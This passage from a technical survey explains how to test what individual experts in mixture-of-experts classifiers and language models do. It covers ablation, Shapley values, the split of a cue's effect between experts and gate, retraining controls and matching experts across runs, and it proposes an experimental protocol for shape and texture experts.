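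This requires knowing which experts to remove together. A set of E experts has 2^E subsets, which is 8 for the cat example, 1,024 for ten experts and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64. If only eight experts are active for an input and nothing replaces the removed ones, 256 subsets are enough for one layer, but each further layer multiplies that number.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, summarise all the subsets in one number per expert. An expert's value is the average change in the result when it joins the mixture, taken over all possible orders of adding the experts one at a time. If the result is 1 for "cat" and 0 otherwise, A and B each get 0.5 and the texture expert gets 0. This corrects the misleading impression from single removals that neither A nor B mattered.

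Shapley values still depend on what one measures and how one handles the gate weights. For the total margin with the weights kept, the values are +0.64, +0.56 and −0.40. These equal the experts' contributions, because each expert adds the same amount whichever others are present. With renormalised weights, the values are +1.08, +1.03 and −1.31. Both sets add up to +0.80, but the texture expert's value is more than three times as large in magnitude in the second.

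Exact Shapley values also require a result for every subset of experts. Sampling random orders reduces the number of subsets to test. *SHAPE* (2026) calculates similar values for a language model without rerunning it, using records of which experts the gate selected together. The paper states that these are not exact Shapley values over all subsets. Selection records cannot show what the model would have answered without a particular expert.

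Removing an expert can also give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Suppose the experts' combined output s is always between 3 and 5 in training, and a neuron in a later layer computes ReLU(2 − s). The neuron always outputs 0, so training doesn't correct its effect on the class. If removing an expert lowers s to 1, the neuron outputs 1 and may change the answer. That change would come from the neuron's arbitrary response rather than from losing the expert's information. Shapley values can make this problem worse, because the average subset they use lacks half of the experts.

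### Class accuracy on ImageNet without one expert

In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, an early study of image classifiers, Oldfield and colleagues (2024) asked how accuracy on each class would change without a given expert. They designed a layer, μMoE, that stores the weights of many linear experts in compressed form, which makes it practical to use thousands of them. They added it to two pretrained image networks, CLIP and DINO, and fine-tuned these on ImageNet. Then they set one expert's weights to zero at a time, left the rest of the computation unchanged and recorded the relative drop in accuracy for each of the 1,000 classes.

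For each expert, the researchers calculated the distance between the drops in each class's accuracy when that expert was removed and an ideal pattern in which one class loses all its accuracy and the others lose none. A perfectly specialised expert would score 0. The average score fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024, which the researchers interpret as experts specialising more in single classes.

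The score also depends on the size of the effect. An expert whose removal lowers the accuracy of only one class, by 10 per cent, scores 0.9. An expert whose removal reduces the accuracy of one class to zero and halves that of another scores 0.5. The falling average could therefore partly reflect larger effects rather than more selective ones. The average also leaves out experts whose individual removal changed nothing, including any that other experts can fully replace.

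Removing experts gives direct evidence that some experts in an image classifier affect particular classes, but it doesn't identify which cues those experts use. Oldfield and colleagues call class specialisation an imperfect proxy and note that ImageNet has no labels for properties such as texture.

They also edited a face classifier that correctly identified the hair colour of only 41 per cent of blond men. They changed its blond-hair score according to how closely an image's gate weights resembled the average for this group. Accuracy for the group rose to 85 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 95.9 to 94.9 per cent. This shows that the gate weights help identify the group, but not that particular experts caused the errors, because the edit doesn't change what the experts compute.

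### Whether routing statistics predict the effect of removal

Removing every expert in turn takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate an expert's importance from how often the gate selects it or how large its outputs are. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested four such statistics at five layers in each of three language models, giving 60 combinations. The statistics were how often an expert is active, its average gate weight when active, and the average size and variability of its output.

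For each combination, they took 200 positions in a text and ranked the active experts by the statistic. They set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero, with no substitute, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Then they did the same for the lowest-ranked expert. If the statistic measures importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should worsen the prediction more than removing the lowest-ranked one.

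None of the 60 combinations showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. Cohen's d (the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) was below 0.23 for all of them. But 44 of the 60 effects were positive, including 14 of the 15 for output size, so the statistics may carry a weak signal that 200 positions were too few to confirm. Engmann and colleagues claim only that no statistic gave a reliably positive effect, which does not mean the effects are exactly zero.

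As a control, the researchers ranked the active experts by their gate weights at the position being tested. Only the last layer of OLMoE, layer 15, gave a significant effect under the corrected t-test (d = 0.231, 95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.37). The researchers had rejected an effect of 0.222 for one of the four statistics because it did not meet the corrected threshold on the Wilcoxon test. The control effect would also fail that test, with a p-value of 0.019 against a corrected threshold of 0.01.

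Gate weights predicted how much removing an expert changed the output of its layer. In the Qwen model, the correlation between gate weight and this change was between 0.56 and 0.74 at the five layers tested. But the change in the layer's output was only moderately related to the change in the model's prediction, and not at all in the first layer. An expert with a high gate weight can therefore contribute a lot to its layer's output but little to the model's prediction.

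Redundancy probably explains much of this. In a further test, the researchers removed up to seven of OLMoE's eight active experts from one layer at a time, starting with the expert that had the highest gate weight. They tested layers 0, 1, 7, 8, 9 and 15. In the first five of these layers, removing seven experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats, which corresponds to a drop of about 8 per cent in the probability of the correct token. In layer 15, the loss rose by 0.431 nats, which corresponds to a drop of about 35 per cent.

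Removing experts had much larger effects at some positions than these averages suggest. Even in layer 15, the median loss rose by less than 0.02 nats, but at one position in 20 the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct token to a fourteenth or less. An expert that matters little on average may therefore be essential for a particular prediction. The experiment removed experts from only one layer at a time, so it doesn't show that a model could lose seven of eight experts in all the early layers at once.

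### Knockouts, patches and suitable controls

Removing a single expert can have a large effect. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, studied a small language model with 1,024 very simple experts per layer. Each expert responds to one direction in the hidden state and adds its output along one direction. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", setting one expert to zero lowered the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent.

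In another test, the researchers blocked the gate from selecting an expert. Blocking an expert labelled "temporal" lowered the probability of time words by 34 per cent, and blocking a "geographic" one lowered the probability of place words by 23 per cent. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, which the researchers say is because the gate rarely selected these experts for the test prompts.

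Blocking random experts also had almost no effect, but this control is weak. With 1,024 experts in a layer, a random one is unlikely to be active, and blocking an inactive expert changes nothing. A better control would be to block another expert that was active for the same input.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used such controls in a test that restores an expert's contribution instead of removing it. They gave a language model prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured the margin between "Virginia" and a wrong answer, "Milan". Adding noise to the representation of the road's name reduced this margin. They then restored one expert's contribution from the noise-free run and measured how much of the margin returned. They used the routing from the original runs, without choosing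 substitute experts or renormalising the weights.

In Qwen3, restoring the whole output of layer 44 raised the margin by 0.90 on average. Restoring one frequently used expert raised it about half as much, by 0.46, which was 0.40 more than restoring other active experts did. But restoring that expert never made the correct answer the model's first choice. In Mixtral, which uses two of eight experts at a time, the selected expert restored less than the other active expert. The two together restored more than random pairs did, so the pair was the smallest unit the researchers could link to the answer.

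A suitable control should also test whether removing an expert damages other abilities. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, defined six groups of 16 experts in the language model Command A+, three for languages and three for abilities such as mathematics. They removed each group, let other experts replace it and compared the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size. They counted a group as selective if the largest side effect of removing it was at most a third of the effect on its own language or ability.

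Only the Arabic group passed the stricter statistical rule. Removing it raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80 nats and on English, the worst-affected other language, by 0.43. The result for mathematics depended on the measure. Removing the mathematics group raised the loss on mathematics by 0.37 nats and on general questions by only 0.08, but accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 on general questions. Both accuracy drops are uncertain because the tests used only 25 mathematics questions and 80 general ones.

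### Image experts that a model can do without

*Lit Up but Not Needed* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the ablation study closest to testing experts for a cue, though it concerns a modality rather than a cue. It examined three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models are not ordinary classifiers, but most of the tests asked them to answer yes or no or to choose from a few listed answers. In Qwen3-VL, 727 of the 6,144 experts processed image tokens but hardly any text.

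Removing all 727 experts and letting others replace them lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average over eight tests. On the five main tests, removing random sets of the same size lowered it by 2.4 points. Setting the 727 experts' outputs to zero gave similar results, so the small drop did not depend on the replacements. The model could recognise images almost as well without these experts, although someone who relied on the gate would have called them the vision experts.

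The gate weights reveal little about how much removing experts will lower performance. Among the experts most used for images, one group of 344 received 16.5 per cent of the image routing and hardly any text, while another group of 424 received 17.7 per cent but also processed text. Removing the first group lowered performance by 0.7 points, and removing the second lowered it by 31.5.

To find out why, the researchers removed the second group only where the model processed the image, which lowered the score by 1.0 point, and then only where it processed the question and answer, which lowered it by 30.0. These experts mattered far more for the text than for the image, but this pattern does not hold for every model. Switching off all experts at image positions lowered the score by 3.0 points in Qwen3-VL and 25.5 in Gemma-4.

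With the experts switched off at image positions, other parts of Qwen3-VL still pass image information to the positions where the model computes its answer, so the model may still use the image even though the drop is small. To measure how much the answer depends on the image, one would have to change the image itself.

### Splitting a cue's effect between experts and gate

Likewise, removing the texture expert in the cat example does not stop the classifier from using texture, because shape expert A's margin also falls by 2 points when elephant skin replaces cat fur. If B responds as A does and the gate weights stay fixed, replacing the fur still lowers the total by 0.32 × 2 + 0.28 × 2 = 1.20 after the texture expert is removed.

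Removing an expert can also change the answer when that expert uses no cue. In the earlier mixture of two constant experts, only the gate uses the cue. At x = 3, the gate gives almost all the weight to the expert that always favours "cat". Removing that expert without changing the other expert's weight leaves a total slightly below zero, so the answer changes to "elephant".

To measure the effect of a cue, one has to change the cue and keep the experts. Let x be the original image and x′ the same image with the cue changed. The difference in the output has two parts:

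y(x) − y(x′) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x′)[fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)] + Σᵢ [gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x′)] fᵢ(x)

The first sum is the effect through the experts, with the gate weights held at their values for x′. The second is the effect through the gate, with the experts' outputs held at their values for x. The formula resembles the earlier one for gradients, but it is exact for a change of any size.

Suppose we replace the elephant skin in the cat image with a plain surface. A's gate weight rises from 0.32 to 0.45 and B's from 0.28 to 0.35, while the texture expert's falls from 0.40 to 0.20. The texture expert's margin changes from −1 to 0. For simplicity, we assume that the shape experts respond the same way to elephant skin and a plain surface, so their margins stay at +2. The table combines each image's gate weights with each image's expert outputs.

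| Gate weights from | Experts' outputs from plain image | Experts' outputs from image with elephant skin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain image | +1.60 | +1.40 |
| Image with elephant skin | +1.20 | +0.80 |

The elephant skin lowers the total from +1.60 to +0.80, so its effect is −0.80. If we change the experts' outputs first and then the gate weights, as in the formula, −0.20 of this comes through the experts and −0.60 through the gate. If we change the gate weights first, each path accounts for −0.40.

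The two orders give different results because the paths interact. The elephant skin makes the texture expert favour "elephant" and also gives that expert more weight. One can report both results or their averages, which are −0.30 through the experts and −0.50 through the gate. These averages are the Shapley values of the two paths, and computing them takes only four runs, regardless of the number of experts.

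Ablation would have shown only half of the elephant skin's effect. Removing the texture expert from the original mixture while keeping the other weights raises the total by 0.40, but the skin lowered it by 0.80. Removal measures only the part of the effect that passes through the experts at the original gate weights, and it measures that part correctly only because the texture expert's margin for a plain surface happens to be zero.

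For the two constant experts, the split attributes the whole change in output to the gate. Changing the cue from x = −3 to x = 3 raises the output by 1.99, although the gradient at x = 3 is close to zero.

Under top-k routing, an expert may be active for only one of the two images, so completing the table requires forced routing to get its output for the other. In a deep network, one can record the gate weights in every layer for both images, then run each image with each set of weights. The final cat-minus-elephant margins from these four runs replace the totals in the table, although the two sums in the formula no longer apply. As with ablation, the mixed runs can give later layers unfamiliar inputs, because they combine one image with gate weights the model computed for the other.

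## Retraining without an expert, and whether the division of labour repeats

In papers on mixture classifiers, an ablation usually means leaving an expert out of the design, training the smaller model from the beginning and comparing its accuracy with that of the full model, rather than removing an expert from a trained model. The four-way comparison of role losses on ENRICO was a test of this kind, except that the researchers left out losses instead of experts. Such a test can show whether an expert was worth including, but not what the full model did with it, because the accuracy was measured on a separate model trained without that expert.

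### How retraining hides the use of a cue

Suppose outline o and texture t are each coded +1 for cat and −1 for elephant, and always agree in the training photographs. In the trained mixture, a shape expert contributes 0.2o to the cat-minus-elephant margin and a texture expert contributes 0.8t. For a cat with an elephant's skin, the margin is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model classifies it by texture, as an elephant.

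If we leave out the texture expert and retrain, the remaining expert can classify every ordinary photograph by its outline, and accuracy stays at 100 per cent. It would be a mistake to conclude that the original model ignored texture, because that would be wrong for every image whose outline and texture conflict. If the remaining expert receives the whole image, it may also learn to use texture. Redundancy within one trained model can also hide an expert's importance, but here retraining creates redundancy that the original model did not have.

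A drop in accuracy is no easier to interpret. The smaller model may do worse because it has fewer parameters, or because the expert labelled "texture" relied on outlines.

*VR-JEPA* (2026), a study of models that solve reasoning tasks by generating video, reports separate baselines for switching off the experts in the trained model and for training a model without them. The full model scored 65.9 per cent on familiar kinds of task. Weighting all experts equally lowered the score by 2.0 points, making the model no better than with its experts switched off. The gain therefore depended on how the model combined the experts.

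### Confounds and their controls

Leaving out an expert changes several things at once, and each needs its own control.

| What else differs | Control |
| --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | An ordinary network of the same total size |
| Computation per image | An ordinary network with as many active parameters |
| Averaging of several classifiers | Experts with identical designs and inputs, combined with equal weights |
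| Any division of the inputs, whatever its basis | Random gate weights |
| Effort spent on tuning | The same number of settings tried in every condition |
| Luck of the random seed | Several runs of every condition |
| Remaining experts learning the missing work | Experts trained separately, then frozen |

Averaging alone can raise accuracy substantially. If three classifiers each answer a two-class question correctly 80 per cent of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time. Going from three experts to one would then lower accuracy by almost ten percentage points, even if none of them had specialised.

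"Random gate weights" can mean weights that are drawn once and left untrained, or weights that are redrawn for every image. With fixed weights, the gate still sends similar images to the same expert, so the experts can specialise in the regions it creates. Redrawing the weights for every image prevents this. *UniPool* (2026) instead randomised the gate after training, in three large language models, one deep layer at a time, and average accuracy fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. Those experts had already trained under the learned gate, so the test doesn't show how well they would have done without it.

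In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of final classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They put each classifier on top of a ResNet-18 and controlled for parameter count by giving all three models about 11.4 million parameters.

| Final classifier | Hidden units | Active per image | Validation accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
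| Ordinary | 512 | 512 | 87.86% |
| Dense mixture | 8 × 64 | 512 | 88.24% |
| Top-2 mixture | 8 × 64 | 128 | 88.16% |

The mixtures were 0.3 to 0.4 points more accurate, but the researchers report only one value per model. With 10,000 validation images, sampling error alone would give each accuracy a standard error of about 0.3 points. Most experts were strongly associated with one or two classes, so specialisation by class can be clear even when a mixture is hardly better than an ordinary network. The shared ResNet-18 had probably done most of the recognition before any expert received the features.

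Repeated runs can reverse a conclusion. *More Experts, Worse Dynamics* (2026) compared mixtures with a single expert at predicting how systems change over time. Some runs of the mixture looked competitive, but over five seeds the single expert usually did better and had the lower average error.

### Whether gates learn meaningful divisions

In *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* (2021), Krishnamurthy and Watkins tested whether a gate and its experts find an interpretable division of labour when they train together. They called a division interpretable if, for example, different experts handled different classes, because one could then trace an error to either the gate or an expert.

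A mixture trained on the error of its blended output cleanly separated the classes in repeated runs on six clusters of points in a plane. Three alternatives did not, including scoring each expert separately, which Jacobs and colleagues proposed in 1991 to make experts specialise. One possible reason is that these experts output probabilities, which can't cancel each other as outputs of 3 and −1 can.

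The clean division did not carry over to images. On the MNIST digits, the gate used only three of five experts. When the researchers mixed digits with pictures of clothing, one expert handled both sandals and the digit 4.

In the follow-up paper, *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023) tested whether there was a better division of labour than the one learned in joint training. They trained five experts on one pair of digits each, froze them and trained a gate, which learned to send each digit to the right expert. They then froze this gate and trained new experts under it, and did the same with the gate from ordinary joint training. Averaged over five runs, the test error was 8 per cent with the first gate and 12 per cent with the jointly trained gate. On digits mixed with clothing, the errors were 10 and 15 per cent respectively.

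They concluded that better divisions of labour exist but joint training fails to find them. In a test with two linear experts, the one with the higher learning rate received most of the data, leaving little for the other. This supports their explanation that the experts that get ahead early in training determine the division.

The lower error may simply come from the gate being larger than the experts. Based on the layer sizes in the follow-up, the gate has about 26,000 parameters and each expert about 1,400. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. A gate that always picks the right pair supplies log₂ 5 = 2.32 of them, leaving one bit to the expert. With the clean division, the much larger gate therefore does more of the classification, which could reduce errors whether or not the pairs are meaningful. Repeating the experiment with a small gate and large experts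 would test this.

In the follow-up, a single expert trained on all digits had an error of 9.6 per cent, against 3.8 per cent for the mixture. The mixture had about 24 times as many parameters, which may explain some of the difference.

### What frozen experts gain and lose

Freezing the remaining experts stops them from learning the work of the one left out. With only two experts, freezing makes retraining unnecessary, because the remaining expert always has a weight of 1 and the reduced model is just that frozen expert. With three or more, a newly trained gate can still compensate by weighting the others differently. Freezing also keeps each expert the same across runs, so one can test it once and reuse it in every run.

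The drawback is that the experts can't adapt to each other. An expert trained only on zeros and sevens can only classify a digit as a zero or a seven, so the mixture depends heavily on the gate.

In *Revisiting Single-gated Mixtures of Experts*, Royer, Karmanov and colleagues (2023) measured part of this drawback in image classifiers. They grouped the training images by their features in an ordinary network, used the groups to set the gate and trained 20 experts independently. The gate could not collapse because it stayed fixed while the experts trained. To keep experts from forgetting classes outside their group, they also gave images from other groups some weight in each expert's training. They then combined each expert's output with the ordinary network's.

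Repeatedly updating the gate and the experts raised accuracy on tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by 1.37 points. The gain was only 0.43 points when the experts' answers were already combined with the ordinary network's, so ensembling recovered much of the accuracy lost through separate training.

A test on frozen experts is evidence about the frozen model. If the experts in the classifier in use were trained jointly, they may now use different cues from those they started with.

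### Why experts have no fixed identity

Expert 3 in one training run cannot be compared directly with expert 3 in another run of the same design, because the numbering is arbitrary. The mixture's output is a sum, so swapping two experts along with their gate vectors and constants leaves it unchanged. Four experts have 24 possible orders, and 20 have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Adding the same vector to every gate vector also leaves the output unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between scores.

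Tran, Bui and colleagues proved in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) that these are the only such freedoms in a dense mixture of ReLU experts with a linear gate, provided that the experts are all distinct and so are the differences between gate vectors. Two such mixtures that give the same output for every input must therefore contain the same experts, though possibly in a different order.

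The proof does not cover every kind of expert. In the earlier example, a single logistic expert gave the same predictions as two constant experts and a gate. Under top-k routing, an expert can behave in any way on inputs that never reach it, so forced routing may reveal differences between two models that always agree in normal use.

Separate training runs rarely produce the same function, but they produce functions with similar accuracy, which can come from different divisions of labour among the experts. There are 945 ways to split ten digits into five pairs, and Krishnamurthy and Watkins showed that a gate can learn several of them.

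### Matching experts before comparing runs

Comparing two runs requires deciding which experts correspond. The usual method calculates a distance between every expert in one run and every expert in the other, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently.

For example, suppose that in the first run, changing the outline shifts the first expert's margin by 6 points and changing the texture shifts it by 2, while the second expert's margin shifts by 2 and 4. In the second run, the experts' shifts are (2, 5) and (5, 2). Pairing the experts in order gives distances of 5 and 3.6 between their shifts, while swapping them gives 1 and 1. The second run's second expert is therefore the counterpart of the first run's first expert, the shape expert.

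Tran and colleagues matched experts by their weights instead. One method compared gate vectors after subtracting their average, and the other compared the experts' internal weights in a form that ignores the order of neurons. In image transformers with four experts, both methods usually chose one of the best few of the 24 possible ways to pair the experts between two runs. After matching, the researchers could gradually blend the weights of the two runs with little rise in error, which suggests that the runs had found similar solutions. However, their runs differed only in the mixture layer. If the whole network starts from new random weights, the channels of one run don't correspond to those of another, so researchers have to compare the experts' responses to the same images.

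*PRISM* (2026) matched experts across seeds in a model that learns from several existing vision models, its teachers. Experts again divided into groups that served particular teachers, most sharply in the early and middle layers. *Beyond Routing* grouped the experts from ten seeds by how similarly they represented images, rather than pairing them one to one.

Matching always makes runs look more alike, because it selects the best pairing even among unrelated experts. One should therefore match experts on one half of the test images, compare them on the other half, and report how similar randomly generated experts look after the same procedure. To compare only the routing, one can use the adjusted Rand index, which needs no matching. It measures whether two groupings put the same pairs of items together, and is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. *Routing in Gradient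 Space* (2026) uses it to compare the division among experts with the known tasks in the data.

### Initial weights and experts for a single feature

A division can also repeat because every run started with it. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) studied this in small artificial models in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. Each input was a list of independent features, most of which were usually zero in the main tests. The gate chose one expert per input, and that expert had to compress the list into a few numbers and reconstruct it.

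When the researchers initialised the gate so that each of four experts responded to one feature, each expert came to represent only that feature, without interference. When they assigned groups of features at random, each expert cleanly represented only the most important feature or features in its group.

They then trained 100 larger models with ten experts each, for each of two ways of starting the gate.

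| Features an expert represents cleanly | Standard random start | Start with assigned groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 461 experts | 335 experts |
| One | 387 | 382 |
| Two or more | 152 | 283 |

Even when the data consisted of separate features, the standard random initialisation left nearly half of the experts with no feature of their own. When an input contained only the single feature that an expert represented cleanly, the gate routed the input to that expert 67 per cent of the time after random initialisation, and every time after an initialisation that assigned features to experts.

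Chaudhari and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to large models. Cues in photographs also differ from their features, because outline and fur are strongly correlated. But the results suggest that if repeated runs all start with the same assignment, their agreement is weak evidence of what the data would have produced.

### Specialisation and accuracy

If specialisation reliably improved accuracy, a good score would at least hint that the experts had divided the work. The evidence is mixed.

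Lv, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, controlled specialisation directly. They treated each gate vector as a typical input for its expert and penalised the model when another expert responded too strongly to it. Lower values of a setting α, which ranged from 0 to 1, made the penalty stricter and so required more specialisation. In a language model with 64 experts per layer, every value they tried beat ordinary training, and the mildest, α = 1, worked best. With 256 experts, the best value was 0.5. They suggest that when there are few experts, each must remain more general so that some combination can handle any input.

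In image classifiers, the effect of penalising unequal use of the experts depends on the gate. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained mixtures of 20 experts on CIFAR-100 and measured how much information the choice of expert gave about the class. The penalty raised this from 0.97 to 4.18 bits, but raised the error from 46.0 to 48.3 per cent. With a gate that took the experts' own computations into account, the same penalty raised the information from 1.79 to 3.68 bits and left the error at about 45 per cent.

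Divisions that people find natural may not suit the model. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, trained experts to reconstruct sketches of five kinds of object. Routing by the object's label gave an error of 16.6, while learned routing reached about 15.7. The best learned version had seven experts and the labelled one had five, so part of the gain may come from the extra experts. The result also may not carry over to classification, where the style of a drawing matters less than in reconstruction.

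Accuracy is a poor guide to how a model has divided work among its experts, because very different divisions can produce similar accuracy. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), three training objectives produced either diffuse routing or nearly one expert per task, with comparable accuracy. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the effective number of experts per input in an emotion classifier rose from 1.88 to 3.25 without a significant change in accuracy.

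### A protocol for one shape expert and one texture expert

Suppose a classifier mixes the class scores of two experts that have the same architecture and both receive the whole image. Its designers pretrained one (the shape expert) on silhouettes and the other (the texture expert) on small, shuffled patches, then trained everything together on ordinary photographs. The claim to test is that the finished classifier uses outline mainly through the shape expert and texture mainly through the texture expert.

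| Condition | What it checks |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Full mixture | The claim itself |
| 2. Shape expert only, retrained | Whether the design needs the texture expert |
| 3. Texture expert only, retrained | Whether the design needs the shape expert |
| 4. Two experts pretrained on ordinary photographs | Whether the roles come from the cue pretraining |
| 5. One ordinary network of the same size | The effect of size and computation |
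| 6. Full mixture with both gate weights fixed at 0.5 | The effect of averaging without a gate |
| 7. Frozen experts with a trained gate | Whether joint training changed the roles |

Condition 5 needs only one ordinary network, because both experts run on every image and so all parameters are active. Each condition gets the same number of tuning trials, then ten new runs with seeds 1 to 10, for a total of 70 new runs. Comparing two conditions seed by seed gives ten differences in accuracy. If their standard deviation is 0.4 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval around their average is about ±0.3 points.

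The main measurement uses new images that combine two outlines with two textures. For each change of cue, let Δ be the change in a quantity and let a bar mark its average over the two images. Averaging the two orders of the earlier split between experts and gate gives:

Δy = Σᵢ ḡᵢ Δfᵢ + Σᵢ f̄ᵢ Δgᵢ

Each term of the first sum is the effect through one expert, and the second sum is the effect through the gate. Suppose the outline in an image changes from an elephant's to a cat's while the elephant skin stays. The shape expert's margin rises from −2 to +2 and its gate weight from 0.5 to 0.7. The texture expert's margin rises from −2 to −1 and its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The total rises by 3.1, of which 2.4 comes through the shape expert, 0.4 through the texture expert and 0.3 through the gate.

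A run supports the claim if, on average over the images, more than half of the outline's effect passes through the shape expert and more than half of the texture's effect passes through the texture expert. At least nine of the ten runs in condition 1 should support the claim. Even if each run had a 50 per cent chance of doing so by luck, nine or more would do so only about 1 per cent of the time. In condition 4 the experts have no names, so one first has to match them across runs using separate images.

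Two or more failures in condition 1, such as the outline working mostly by changing the gate weights, would count against the cue explanation, whatever the accuracy of conditions 2 and 3. If the shape expert alone does as well as the full mixture after retraining, the design doesn't need a texture expert, but the original classifier may still have relied on one. If accuracy drops without the texture expert but the measurements show that texture worked mainly through the shape expert, the explanation is wrong even though the retrained ablation seemed to confirm it.
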